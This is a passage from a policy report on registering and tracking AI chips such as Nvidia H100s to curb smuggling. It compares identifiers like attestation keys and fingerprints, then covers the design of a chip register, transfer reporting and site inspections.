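1. The registry sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and returns the signature.
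3. The registry checks the signature with the public key in the chip's entry.

A forger can't reuse old replies, because each one answers only an old challenge. Another device can pass as chip 4711 only if someone has extracted the chip's secret key. The owner could also forward the challenge to the real chip in Shenzhen and return its reply. The registry would then have identified the right chip, but it would need to time the reply to estimate even roughly where the chip was.

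### Device keys and attestation

Nvidia already uses device keys for attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software controlling it. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process from Nvidia's patents, presentations and open-source code, and from their own experiments.

The factory burns a unique secret key into each GPU's fuses, and only a security processor on the chip can read it. Each time the GPU starts, it measures its firmware and certain security settings. It derives a second key from these measurements and uses it to sign the attestation reports. The original key signs a certificate for the second one, so a verifier (the program checking the chip) can link the two.

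The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's reporting key up to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's top certificate, in case the server's owner has tampered with the one on the server. It also uses an online Nvidia service to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It then requests a signed report with 64 measurements and compares them with reference values from Nvidia.

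A registry mainly needs the certificates and the signature, because a chip can fail the comparison of measurements and still be the right chip. Nvidia has warned that its diagnostic software can cause this. The software repairs some Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) by breaking fuses to turn off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements and can make a genuine chip fail attestation. A registry that treated every failure as a sign of smuggling would wrongly flag honest owners.

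Many of the chips that matter for export controls have this feature. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the H100 and H200 as well as the H20 and H800, which Nvidia designed for China. The process is the same for the newer Blackwell generation, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. But Nvidia introduced confidential computing with Hopper, so the older A100 and A800 do not have it.

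The attestation process that Gu and colleagues describe requires more than a suitable GPU. The verifier runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated software environment that needs a compatible Intel or AMD processor. Some H100s may be in servers that lack such a processor, or whose owners have never set up the virtual machine. To make attestation routine, a registry's operator would have to require owners to set up this environment, or get Nvidia to provide a simpler identity check.

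The process also depends on Nvidia. If someone stole the company's signing keys, or a government forced it to cooperate, a fake device could receive a valid certificate. A registry could limit the damage by recording each chip's public key at the factory, so that a fake certified later would match no entry. BIS might have little need for this safeguard, but a country that joined a treaty with the United States would have good reason to ask for it.

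### How secure are the keys?

Nvidia designed confidential computing to protect a cloud customer's data from whoever operates the servers, not to prevent chip smuggling. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats it does not address. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia's design does not cover attacks that involve opening the GPU package and probing its internal connections, because this is considered highly impractical.

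That assumption is less safe for a registry. The owner of a smuggled chip can keep it for years, has a strong reason to attack it, and may have enough spare chips to ruin a few in practice attempts. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, say that someone with physical access might be able to extract a key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. Neither of the two studies they cite attacked an H100. One appeared in 2021, before that chip existed, and the other concerned a different processor design. An attack on Nvidia's key is plausible, but these studies are weak evidence of how much it would cost.

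The effort an attack takes per chip matters more than whether the attack is possible. Each GPU has its own key, so extracting one lets a smuggler impersonate only one chip. To hide the loss of an order the size of Hao Global's, a smuggler would have to repeat delicate laboratory work about 7,000 times and keep the chips working so they could be sold. A design flaw that exposed keys through software would be much more dangerous, because a smuggler could use it on every chip of the same model.

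Such flaws can be difficult to fix. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that leading AI chips lack hardware security modules, specialised processors for protecting keys. They expect verification features on existing AI chips to have flaws that nobody can repair without replacing the hardware. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They worry most about complicated features, such as checking what a chip is computing. Signing a challenge is much simpler, so it should be easier to secure, though a leaked key could also require replacing the chip.

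Owners could instead put existing chips in protective enclosures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes enclosures that show signs of tampering from those that respond to it, for example by destroying the secrets inside. Enclosures that only show tampering are probably simpler and quicker to build, since they do not need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. They are useful only if someone inspects them, but an owner would struggle to tamper with a large share of a data centre's enclosures without an inspector noticing. Designers would also have to deal with the heat from AI chips, which produce much more of it than the small security processors that such enclosures usually protect.

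### Physical unclonable functions

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, turns random manufacturing differences into a response that is unique to one chip. The most common kind uses SRAM, a type of fast memory found in almost every digital chip. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at either 0 or 1. Most cells favour the same value every time because their transistors differ slightly. The resulting pattern of zeros and ones is different for each chip.

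Semiconductor Engineering reports that designers typically use 256 or 1,024 bytes of memory for this. Some cells are so evenly balanced that their values change from one start to the next, so the chip applies error correction to get a stable result, which it can use as a device key. The advantage over fuses is that the chip creates the key when needed instead of storing it. An attacker who opens the chip with the power off will not find the key, although the physical differences that produce it remain.

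Another kind of PUF sends two identical electrical signals along different paths and records which arrives first. The registry can vary the paths, so each challenge gets its own answer. A factory can make a small chip of this kind for about five cents, according to its inventor, Srinivas Devadas, who told R&D World that customers had bought more than 40 million since 2013 as simple tags for checking whether goods were authentic. The five-cent figure suggests that the circuit is cheap, but it does not include the cost of changing the design of an AI processor.

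The word "unclonable" is too strong. In the talk that SEMI summarised, Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security said that attackers can sometimes reproduce an SRAM PUF by measuring it extensively. He proposed measuring each device repeatedly and using AI to distinguish a real chip's natural variation from an imitation's behaviour. SEMI's summary gives no error rates for this method. Geert-Jan Schrijen of Intrinsic ID, which sells SRAM PUF technology, is more confident in the technology and compares his company's product to human fingerprints. Both speakers have a commercial interest, so a registry would need independent tests before relying on either view.

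The Nvidia identity key that Gu and colleagues describe is stored in fuses, so it does not seem to come from a PUF. Schrijen says engineers can add an SRAM PUF to existing devices through software, but this would be difficult on an H100 without Nvidia's help. The software has to read the memory right after power-on, before anything overwrites it. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so an outside regulator could not install its own.

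### Fingerprints measured by software

Researchers can also look for physical differences between chips by running an ordinary program on the GPU. This resembles a PUF, but it uses circuits the chip already has for other purposes. It would be especially useful for chips already in data centres, including A100s without attestation.

Some measurements can identify a chip's model but not the individual chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding errors in calculations, which are the same for every GPU of a given model. An inspector could use these errors to tell whether a supposed H100 was another model, but not to tell one H100 from another.

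Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of its memory. They ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took 358 snapshots. The pattern hardly changed, with a correlation above 0.9997 between every snapshot and the first. Their program also distinguished the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 processing units, so distinguishing them was much easier than distinguishing two GPUs of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this, and consider Nvidia's attestation the stronger method where it is available.

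Their method is more convincing as a check of a chip's model. An H200's processing units fell into two groups of 66, a B200's into two groups of 74, and an old V100's into no clear groups. If an owner programmed a V100 to report an H200's serial number, this test would probably expose it.

### Tee and Happel's experiment

Tee and Happel tested whether a program could tell apart GPUs of the same model. They adapted a method from Hohentanner and colleagues, in which many parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. Each part records the counter's value when its turn comes. Small hardware differences affect which part wins each race, so the full list of values can serve as a fingerprint.

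Their version takes a seed, a number that determines which parts are in each race and how long they wait before starting. They rented 24 Nvidia H200s from the cloud company vast.ai and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds. This produced 480 fingerprints, at about 2.9 seconds each.

They then simulated a registry. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight of the ten fingerprints as the registered set and used the other two for checking. They compared each new fingerprint with every registered one for the same seed by adding up the differences between corresponding numbers, then picked the closest match. They repeated this for the possible ways of dividing the ten fingerprints.

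The closest match belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Most of the errors came from occasional runs in which a GPU's fingerprint was unusually far from its other fingerprints. Tee and Happel therefore used two new runs and kept whichever matched better, which raised the accuracy to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

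Seeds have to change between checks for the same reason that challenges to a device key do. If the registry always used the same seed, the owner could save the answer, move the GPU to Shenzhen and keep sending the saved answer from Johor. Tee and Happel collected fingerprints from eight GPUs with 16 different seeds and found that each seed produced a clearly different result. The seeds also have to be unpredictable and numerous, or the owner could compute the answers in advance.

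This slows registration, because the registry has to record the right answer for every seed before using it. At eight runs of 2.9 seconds, each seed takes about 23 seconds. Daily checks for five years, each with a new seed, would need about 1,800 seeds, or nearly 12 hours on every GPU before sale. Monthly checks would need only 60 seeds and about 23 minutes. The registry would also have to keep its list secret, because an owner who obtained all 1,800 seeds could record an answer to each in less than an hour and a half and then sell the chip.

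### What the experiment leaves open

The results are promising for such a cheap method, but they come from only 24 GPUs. The more chips are registered, the more likely two are to have similar fingerprints, so Tee and Happel expect that a larger registry would need more runs to stay accurate. At 98.5% accuracy, the lower end of the interval for paired runs, a million checks would produce 15,000 wrong results.

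Tee and Happel's program picked the closest of 24 candidates, so it always gave an answer. An official checking chip 4711 against a registry would instead have to set a limit on how close the fingerprint must be to the one on record. A stricter limit would let fewer substitutes pass but reject more genuine chips. The experiment did not measure how often either error would happen.

Nobody knows yet whether the fingerprints last. Tee and Happel did not test whether they stay the same as a GPU ages, after transport or a restart, or at different temperatures. A data-centre chip may run hot for years, and a change in cooling could make it look like a different chip. Tee and Happel suggest correcting for such effects or registering each GPU under several conditions, which would lengthen registration further. Alpay and Alpay's six-hour run is mildly encouraging, but it used a different measurement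 on a different GPU and was too short to show the effects of ageing.

The hardest problem is that an adversary might learn to simulate a particular GPU well enough to predict its answers, even though a fingerprint has no stored key to steal. Tee and Happel did not try this. They developed the program by trial and error and do not fully understand which hardware features produce the differences between GPUs, partly because Nvidia keeps its designs secret, so it is hard to say how difficult a simulation would be. An adversary might also make the program run faster. Saving even 1%, or 29 milliseconds, could hide a move of thousands of kilometres from a check that times the reply.

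Tee and Happel propose using many different fingerprinting programs, so that an adversary who has beaten the known ones still has to worry about others. This works best for new chips, because the manufacturer can run all the programs in secret before the sale. For chips already in data centres, somebody has to run each new program on the real chip first. An inspector would have to confirm that the right chip was in the rack at the time, or the registry could end up with a substitute's fingerprint.

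### Matching the identifier to the adversary

The table compares the identifiers in rough order of strength. The last row, on software fingerprints, is the least certain because nobody has yet seriously tried to defeat one.

| Identifier | What a forger needs | Cost to the registry | Readiness | Use on chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Ordinary tools | Almost nothing | On every Nvidia GPU | Yes |
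| Serial number read by software | Control of the server and some programming | Almost nothing | On Nvidia's data-centre GPUs | Yes |
| Fused ID | A device that recites the number; altering the original takes a specialist laboratory | A cheap reader and an inspector's visit | Probably on all modern AI chips, but access is unconfirmed | Yes, if the companies can match it to boards |
| Device key with attestation | The secret key, through laboratory work or a design flaw | Software and a compatible server | On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Yes for the H100 and later, no for the A100 |
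| PUF | An accurate model of the circuit's responses | A small circuit and a design change | In use on other kinds of chip | Only with the manufacturer's help, if at all |
| Software fingerprint | A fast and accurate simulation, of unknown difficulty | Seconds per check, but up to hours for registration | Small experiments | Yes, after an inspector has confirmed the chip |

The right identifier depends on who might cheat. IAPS uses three categories of adversary from earlier work by Aarne, Fist and Withers. One category is minimally adversarial owners, who spend little on cheating and very much want to avoid discovery. IAPS gives American technology companies as an example. Serial numbers read by software, with occasional checks of the printed labels, are enough to track their chips. These owners could fake the numbers, but they would gain little and could lose a lot if caught.

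Covertly adversarial owners will spend a lot of money but still want to avoid being caught. IAPS counts international shell companies among them, so the category fits most of the smuggling cases. A registry should require a device key from these owners wherever the chip has one, because it is the only identifier that is both hard to forge and already present on large numbers of AI chips. For an A100, the best available substitute is a fused ID that an inspector reads from the board, if Nvidia confirms it and makes it accessible. Software fingerprints could eventually identify chips with fewer inspector visits.

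Openly adversarial owners, such as hostile states, have large resources and do not mind being caught cheating. IAPS thinks that stopping them requires "provably secure" hardware or software, which no current AI chip offers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also considers an intermediate case, a secret billion-dollar project with expert hardware engineers who might be able to extract keys. A registry facing either kind of owner would need to combine device keys with tamper-evident enclosures and regular visits. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that no single technique is sufficient to protect chips during production, and recommends the strongest protection for the most critical chips.

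A registry could record the label, the UUID, the fused ID and the public key for each chip instead of choosing one. This would add little to the cost of registration and would reveal some substitutions that a single identifier would not. If a smuggler moved the sticker from chip 4711 to an older H100, the sticker would match the registry's entry, but the older chip would sign with the wrong key.

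## Building the register and recording every transfer

An identifier helps track a chip only if someone records it with the chip's owner and location, and updates the entry whenever the chip moves. Most of this is ordinary bookkeeping, and plain serial numbers are enough for it as long as buyers and sellers report honestly.

American law may soon allow the Commerce Department to keep such a register. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, the Chip Security Act as introduced in May 2025 would let the department record the current location and end-user of each exported chip the bill covers, and require licence holders to provide this information. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House included the Act in its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days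 as of 9 December. The provision PolicyRisk describes would permit a register without requiring one, so the department would have to settle most of the design itself.

### Which chips to cover

A register can cover particular types of chip, or only large collections of them. Export controls apply to types, so even a single H100 needs a licence to go to China. For a treaty on AI training, the number of chips someone can use together matters more. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore covers clusters with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

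The treaty counts an H100 as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which puts the limit at 15,824 trillion. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Two standard servers with eight H100s each reach the limit without exceeding it. With a third server in the same building, all 24 chips would have to be registered.

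*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that a limit on computing speed alone is not enough, because 50 older A100s stay below it but have over three times the memory of 16 H100s. The paper recommends adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which the treaty's definition now includes.

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 as a compromise. The treaty would start to monitor training runs at 10^22 operations and ban them at 10^24. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few private individuals would have to register. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors can easily find a site with 10,000 chips but would struggle to find one with fewer than 100. The treaty would still allow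 its technical body to lower the limit, for example to eight.

This limit is less suitable for export control, because smugglers can buy chips a few at a time. The 56 restricted chips that Kondi traced to Chinese universities and research institutes went to several buyers, and some of those purchases would probably have been too small to register. Under the treaty, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips. It mentions registering every loose chip as a stricter option, but does not adopt it because Scher and colleagues expect few to remain after the first inventory.

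A register for export control could instead cover every chip of a controlled type from the factory onwards, and how much an owner has to report could depend on cluster size. The seller could file a single entry for a laboratory that buys four H100s, while a company with thousands would have to confirm all of them regularly.

The November 2026 BIS rule has its own threshold for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This is about 760 H100s at the treaty's rate of 15,824 units per H100. BIS adds together the performance of data centres that share work over a network, so a register would need to record which sites have such links.

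### Enrolling chips at the factory

A register should record chips as early in production as possible, because if a chip disappears before it is recorded, the records won't show that it is missing. Monitoring under the treaty would start with the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory, then follow the chips through testing, packaging and assembly until they are installed in a declared cluster. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

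Several companies would each have to supply part of the entry. The factory would list the fused ID of every working die, if the chips have one. The packaging plant would record which package each die went into, and the card or module manufacturer would add the serial number on the label. Each company would also account for its rejects. If a packaging plant that puts one die in each package received 10,000 dies and shipped 9,400 packages, it would have to produce or document the other 600 dies.

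A register of American chips for sale would be fairly easy to start, because very few companies would need to cooperate. Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis studied a possible American requirement to register AI chips and found that it would involve only two or three vendors. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, and most other designers rented out access to their chips instead of selling them. A treaty would also have to cover the chips that companies keep for themselves and those that Chinese companies design.

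*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly train a model across many small sites. Once officials have located a chip, they would only need to keep monitoring it, provided they can prevent smuggling.

### What an entry contains

Under the treaty, each country reports the location, type and quantity of the chips in its covered clusters, the connections between them, and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". That qualifier is a weakness because a country could submit a count without identifiers for some of its chips, and nobody could then match those chips to earlier records.

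*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes adding each chip's ownership history. The following entry for the imaginary chip 4711 combines these proposals with some fields that the smuggling cases and the BIS rule suggest.

| Field | Entry for chip 4711 | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Serial number, UUID, fused ID and public key | Factory and chip designer |
| Model | H100 with 80 GB of memory | Chip designer |
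| Server | Serial number of the server | Server manufacturer |
| Owner | Company name, ultimate parent and its headquarters | Buyer |
| Location | Data centre in Johor and the company that operates it | Owner and data-centre operator |
| Use | Rented to outside customers | Owner |
| Status | In use, with the date of the last confirmation | Owner |
| History | Every earlier holder, with dates | Registrar, from transfer reports |

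The ultimate parent matters because BIS applies different rules to companies headquartered in China than to those headquartered in the United States. The use field needs updating as well as the owner field. Morrison Foerster explains that, under the November rule, an owner may need a licence when it starts renting out chips it previously used for something else, even if it had no part in the original export.

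The operator of a building can check the owner's declaration by confirming whether the chips are there. Two operators denied having Megaspeed's servers. If a register had required this confirmation, officials could have learned of the denials as soon as the company declared the location.

### Reporting a sale

Both sides should report a sale. If the seller's word were enough, a smuggler could get rid of an awkward entry by reporting a sale to a company that never received the chips. A safer procedure has four steps:

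1. The seller tells the registrar which chips it wants to sell, who is buying them and where they will go.
2. The registrar checks that the seller holds those chips and that the buyer is a real company with a suitable site, then marks the chips as in transit.
3. The buyer reads the serial numbers on arrival and confirms them.
4. The registrar changes the owner. Until then, the seller remains responsible for the chips.

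The check in the second step is essential because a front company will confirm any delivery. Hao Global, the dormant Texas company, could easily have done so.

The treaty would require 14 days' notice of every transfer, including those within a country. Its technical body would have to approve each one, and inspectors could watch. Advance notice gives officials a chance to stop a suspicious shipment, whereas they may learn of it too late from a report filed a week after the sale. But these rules would be a heavy burden on a company moving servers between two of its own buildings. An export-control register could require advance notice for shipments abroad and sales to new owners, and accept later reports for other moves.

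The United States would find it harder to impose these duties on foreign companies. Convergence Analysis found precedents for making American companies report transfers of sensitive goods, such as military technology, but none for sales between two companies abroad. It suggested expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Companies that refused to report could lose access to American supplies, including future AI chips. Convergence Analysis expected allied governments to object.

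The November 2026 rule's duty to report licence-exempt sales to American-owned buyers also applies to re-exporters, which ship goods from one foreign country to another. BIS therefore already requires reports on some sales that take place entirely outside the United States.

### Repairs, losses and scrapped chips

A repair can make the register inaccurate. If a technician replaces a faulty module in an eight-chip server, the server keeps its serial number but now contains a different chip. The repairer should therefore report the serial numbers of both modules and say where the faulty one went. Otherwise the register would list the faulty module as still working in the server and the replacement as still in the warehouse.

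Under the House China Select Committee's text of the Chip Security Act, a company with an export licence or other authorisation would have to tell BIS promptly if it received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to introduce this requirement. The requirement would help when a seller receives such information, but a seller who never asks may not receive any, and a later owner without an authorisation would not have to report.

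Regular inventories would check on chips without waiting for a tip. The treaty would make each country update its register at least every 90 days. If owners had to confirm every chip on the same schedule, the registrar would notice when an owner stopped replying. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed periodic inventories at the buyer's site as one acceptable security measure. It would also have let American companies certify that all their chips were accounted for, if the department was satisfied that the companies had continuous and secure control of the chips.

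Owners would also need to prove that a chip has been scrapped, since they could otherwise report a smuggled chip as broken. Under the treaty, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until officials have overseen its destruction and issued a certificate. Owners could not salvage or resell its parts without permission. Supervised destruction also stops a smuggler from substituting a dead chip for a working one. Governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price to give owners a reason to hand them over.

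### Who runs it and who can read it

BIS is the obvious choice to run an American register, because it already has the licence files and the power to investigate. Nvidia has better technical information, but it could not easily compel AMD's customers to report, and it has a commercial interest in how many chips go missing. Manufacturers could supply the factory records, and BIS could keep the history of owners.

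A treaty would need a registrar that rivals could accept. Scher and colleagues propose that each country submit its register to a technical body under a council initially made up of the United States and China. Either country could veto the body's decisions. The two would also keep checking each other independently, so neither would have to rely entirely on the shared register.

Few people need to see a whole entry. A buyer needs to know whether the seller is the recorded owner and whether anyone has reported the chip missing. A customs officer inspecting a chip needs to know its last approved destination. Investigators need the full history, but only for particular chips, and the register should record each search.

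### Adding chips that are already in use

For chips already sold, the registrar would have to take a census of owners. The treaty proposes comparing two sets of records:

- Owners declare the chips they have, with locations and serial numbers.
- Chip designers, server manufacturers and distributors provide their sales records for the previous few years.

Suppose sales records show that a company bought 5,000 H100s, but it declares only 4,200. It would have to show that it still has the other 800 or name the next buyer, who would then have to account for them in the same way. Comparing sales records with declarations can also reveal a chip that an owner has declared but no seller has recorded selling to them, which may point to an unreported reseller.

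The census can cover most chips quickly because most are in a small number of large data centres. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest covered clusters, those with 16 to 100, could take two years. That is hard to reconcile with the main text of the treaty, which gives countries 120 days to find and register every covered cluster. The two-year estimate seems more realistic for small clusters, which satellites cannot detect and whose owners may not know about the rule.

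Power consumption, satellite images and interviews with technicians could help inspectors find undeclared sites. These methods work poorly for small collections of smuggled chips, and the smugglers' customers in China would have little reason to answer an American census. BIS could still ask the last known owner outside China about the chips.

Census entries would also be less reliable than factory entries, because a chip's early history would depend on the records its owners and sellers have kept. The register should therefore show which parts of an entry come from a declaration and which from a sales record.

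### Protecting the factory's list

A register is easier to falsify if someone can secretly alter the list of chips it started from. An employee working with smugglers could delete the records of 2,000 chips from the factory's database, and nobody would look for those chips. Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a kind of fingerprint of its list, so that others could detect later changes.

The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Finding a second text with the same string is practically impossible. TSMC would proceed as follows:

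1. It lists the fused ID of every chip in a batch.
2. It computes the hash of each ID.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and computes a hash of each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash is left. This final hash is the Merkle root.
4. It publishes the root and keeps the list private.
5. It publishes a new root whenever it adds another batch, without revealing how many chips the batch contains.

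If an employee later deleted chip 4711, the altered list would produce a different root. An inspector with permission to see the list could repeat the calculation and see that the result did not match the published root. The employee could not hide the deletion by changing TSMC's copy of the root, because other people would have copies too.

TSMC could also prove that one chip was on the list without showing the rest. It would give the inspector that chip's ID and the hashes needed to calculate the root. For a million chips, this takes only about 20 hashes. But a fused ID usually describes a wafer and a position on it, so someone who saw a neighbouring chip's hash might guess that chip's ID by trying likely positions. TSMC could prevent this by adding a secret random number to each ID before hashing it.

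The technique is well established. Cankaya points out that a public system for checking website certificates has used it since 2013 and has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates. He expects the technique to cost TSMC practically nothing.

His evidence that insiders might alter the list is weaker. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three current and former TSMC employees for allegedly stealing manufacturing secrets, and investigators found that they had taken more than 1,000 photographs of company screens. Photographing a screen does not require the ability to change a production database. But the precaution is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the risk is small. Taking it before a dispute over missing chips began would also give people less reason to suspect that someone had already changed the records.

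The root does not show where any chip went. TSMC's list could be accurate even if no one knew who held half the chips on it. Cankaya mentions a method by Zhang and Guin (2019) in which each company in the supply chain signs the chip's ID when it passes the chip on. This would protect the record of reported transfers, but a smuggler could still leave the last transfer unreported.

The root also can't show that the first list was complete. If TSMC left 10,000 chips off the list before calculating the root, the calculation would still work. Cankaya considers this unlikely for past production, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much interest in hiding them. His argument is weaker for future batches, because a government that knows inspectors will rely on the list has a reason to keep chips off it from the start. Inspectors would need to compare the list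 with something else, such as the number of wafers that entered the factory.

### Finding out how many chips are missing

With a factory list and regular reports from owners, the registrar can calculate how many chips are missing. Suppose that manufacturers have made 1,000,000 chips. Owners have registered 930,000 and confirmed them in the latest inventory, and officials have certified the destruction of another 20,000. The calculation is:

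1,000,000 made − 930,000 registered − 20,000 retired = 50,000 unaccounted for

The total alone gives an investigator little to work with. The register also shows who last held each of the missing chips:

| Last recorded holder | Missing chips | What the register shows |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company in Malaysia | 30,000 | It did not return its latest inventory |
| A distributor in Singapore | 12,000 | It reported a sale that the buyer has not confirmed |
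| 400 small owners | 8,000 | They have not replied for more than a year |

Enquiries to two companies would cover 84% of the missing chips. Some explanations might be innocent, since the distributor's chips could still be on a ship and the cloud company could have sent its inventory to the wrong address. The figure of 50,000 is therefore the number of chips to ask about, not an estimate of how many were smuggled.

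This calculation does not require a number that is hard to forge. If every holder reports honestly, a printed serial number links the factory entry to the latest owner as well as a secret key does. The main problems would be late reports and typing mistakes.

The registrar can also use plain numbers to catch some dishonest reports. Suppose 600 of the numbers have each been reported by two different owners. The 930,000 entries then describe only 929,400 different chips, and the number unaccounted for rises to 50,600. For each duplicated number, at least one of the two owners has made a mistake or has a copy. The registrar can also reject any number that is not on the factory's list, so a smuggler cannot simply invent one.

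This works only if both owners report. If chip 4711 is in Shenzhen and only the owner of a dummy in Johor reports its number, the register receives that number once and counts the chip as present. The balance would also miss any chips that the factory never listed.

### Secrecy, privacy, theft and cost

Companies have good reason to worry about who can read a register, because it would show how much computing power each of them has, and new orders could reveal their plans. Limiting access would remove much of this risk. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could check samples of sales records instead of reading them all. They also cite the 1991 START I treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their strategic weapons through a classified agreement. Governments have accepted confidential exchanges about more sensitive things than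 chips, but a company may still fear that a foreign government would pass its data to a competitor.

The simplest way to protect private individuals is to leave them out of the register. A register of data-centre chips would not include gaming cards. For someone with a few older AI chips, a record of the original sale would probably be enough.

Allied governments may object more strongly. Convergence Analysis warned that worldwide reporting to BIS would raise fears of American surveillance. Each country could keep its own register and share only totals and the numbers of missing chips, but BIS would then have to trust foreign registrars to report chips missing from companies in their own countries. Convergence Analysis also argued that registration would not slow innovation, because it restricts nothing by itself, but acknowledged that a register would make it easier to limit computing power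 later. The argument therefore probably won't reassure companies that oppose such limits.

A stolen register would be useful to spies and thieves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit tracking features on chips to locate or disable those in government and military systems. Stealing a separate database wouldn't let an attacker disable chips, but it would reveal where many of them are. That would matter less for the largest data centres, which are already visible from space and often in the news. For military sites, the registrar could keep a separate classified list.

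The thief would also get a list of valid serial numbers to print on false labels. Public keys would be much less useful to a forger, who can't sign anything with them. This is a good reason to record the public key of every chip that has a device key.

The cost of basic reporting should be modest. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield describes chip producers and sellers as sophisticated companies that are "fully capable" of tracking and reporting transfers. This is plausible for Nvidia and large cloud companies, which need inventories for their accounts, but less plausible for small resellers.

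The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking. The dispute is about checking where chips are, but a register of owners and declared locations needs no new technology on the chip.

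Following up on the reports would probably cost more than collecting them. If the average owner in the example had 1,000 chips, the registrar would receive 930 inventory files every quarter. A computer could compare these in minutes, but staff would have to contact the 400 small owners who had stopped replying, and Convergence Analysis described BIS as severely underfunded. The president could order BIS to start a register, but BIS would normally need Congress to approve any extra money to run it.

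## Inspecting chips when identifiers can be faked

If a chip is in Shenzhen but its owner in Johor keeps confirming that it is in the rack, the registry will show no discrepancy. Someone has to inspect the site to discover that the chip is missing. Inspectors can't check every chip, so they have to check a random sample and judge from it how many could be missing. Good fakes make this harder, because an inspector can examine a substitute and still record the original chip as present.

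BIS already sends officers to foreign buyers to check on goods after shipment. In fiscal year 2024, it selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports of all kinds to China and Hong Kong for these checks, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald thinks BIS makes very few routine checks on AI chips. BIS staff pick the shipments that look most suspicious, which is a sensible way to catch smugglers but can't show what share of all chips is missing. Estimating that share requires a random sample.

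### The steps of an inspection

CNAS, Shavit and IAPS have each described how to inspect AI chips. Their proposals differ in detail but fit together into one procedure:

1. The inspector draws chips at random from the register and keeps the list secret.
2. The inspector arrives at short notice and checks who the company's representatives are.
3. The inspector names the chips, and staff show where each one is.
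4. The inspector reads each chip's identifiers and compares them with the register.
5. The inspector looks for signs of tampering.
6. The inspector photographs the chips and records any that the owner failed to produce.

Prosecutors say that one of the Super Micro defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. IAPS therefore wants companies to submit the names and credentials of their representatives in advance. It also wants inspectors to test whether the equipment works, which would have exposed the dummy equipment in that case.

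For the fifth step, Shavit argued that most attacks on a chip's hardware cause physical damage that an owner would struggle to hide from an inspector. This helps against someone who has opened a chip to extract its key, but less against someone who has moved a sticker with a hair dryer, which leaves the chip untouched.

BIS rates a check as "unverified" if its officer could not complete it, for example because the buyer refused to cooperate or the officer could not get into the building. If this happens in a random sample, inspectors should count the chip as missing until the owner produces it. Otherwise owners could avoid awkward checks by refusing entry. Inspectors also have to carry out every check selected for the sample. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 23 of the checks BIS had selected between 2020 and 2024 never took place, and that managers learned of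 this only from the audit.

### Visits, returned chips and video

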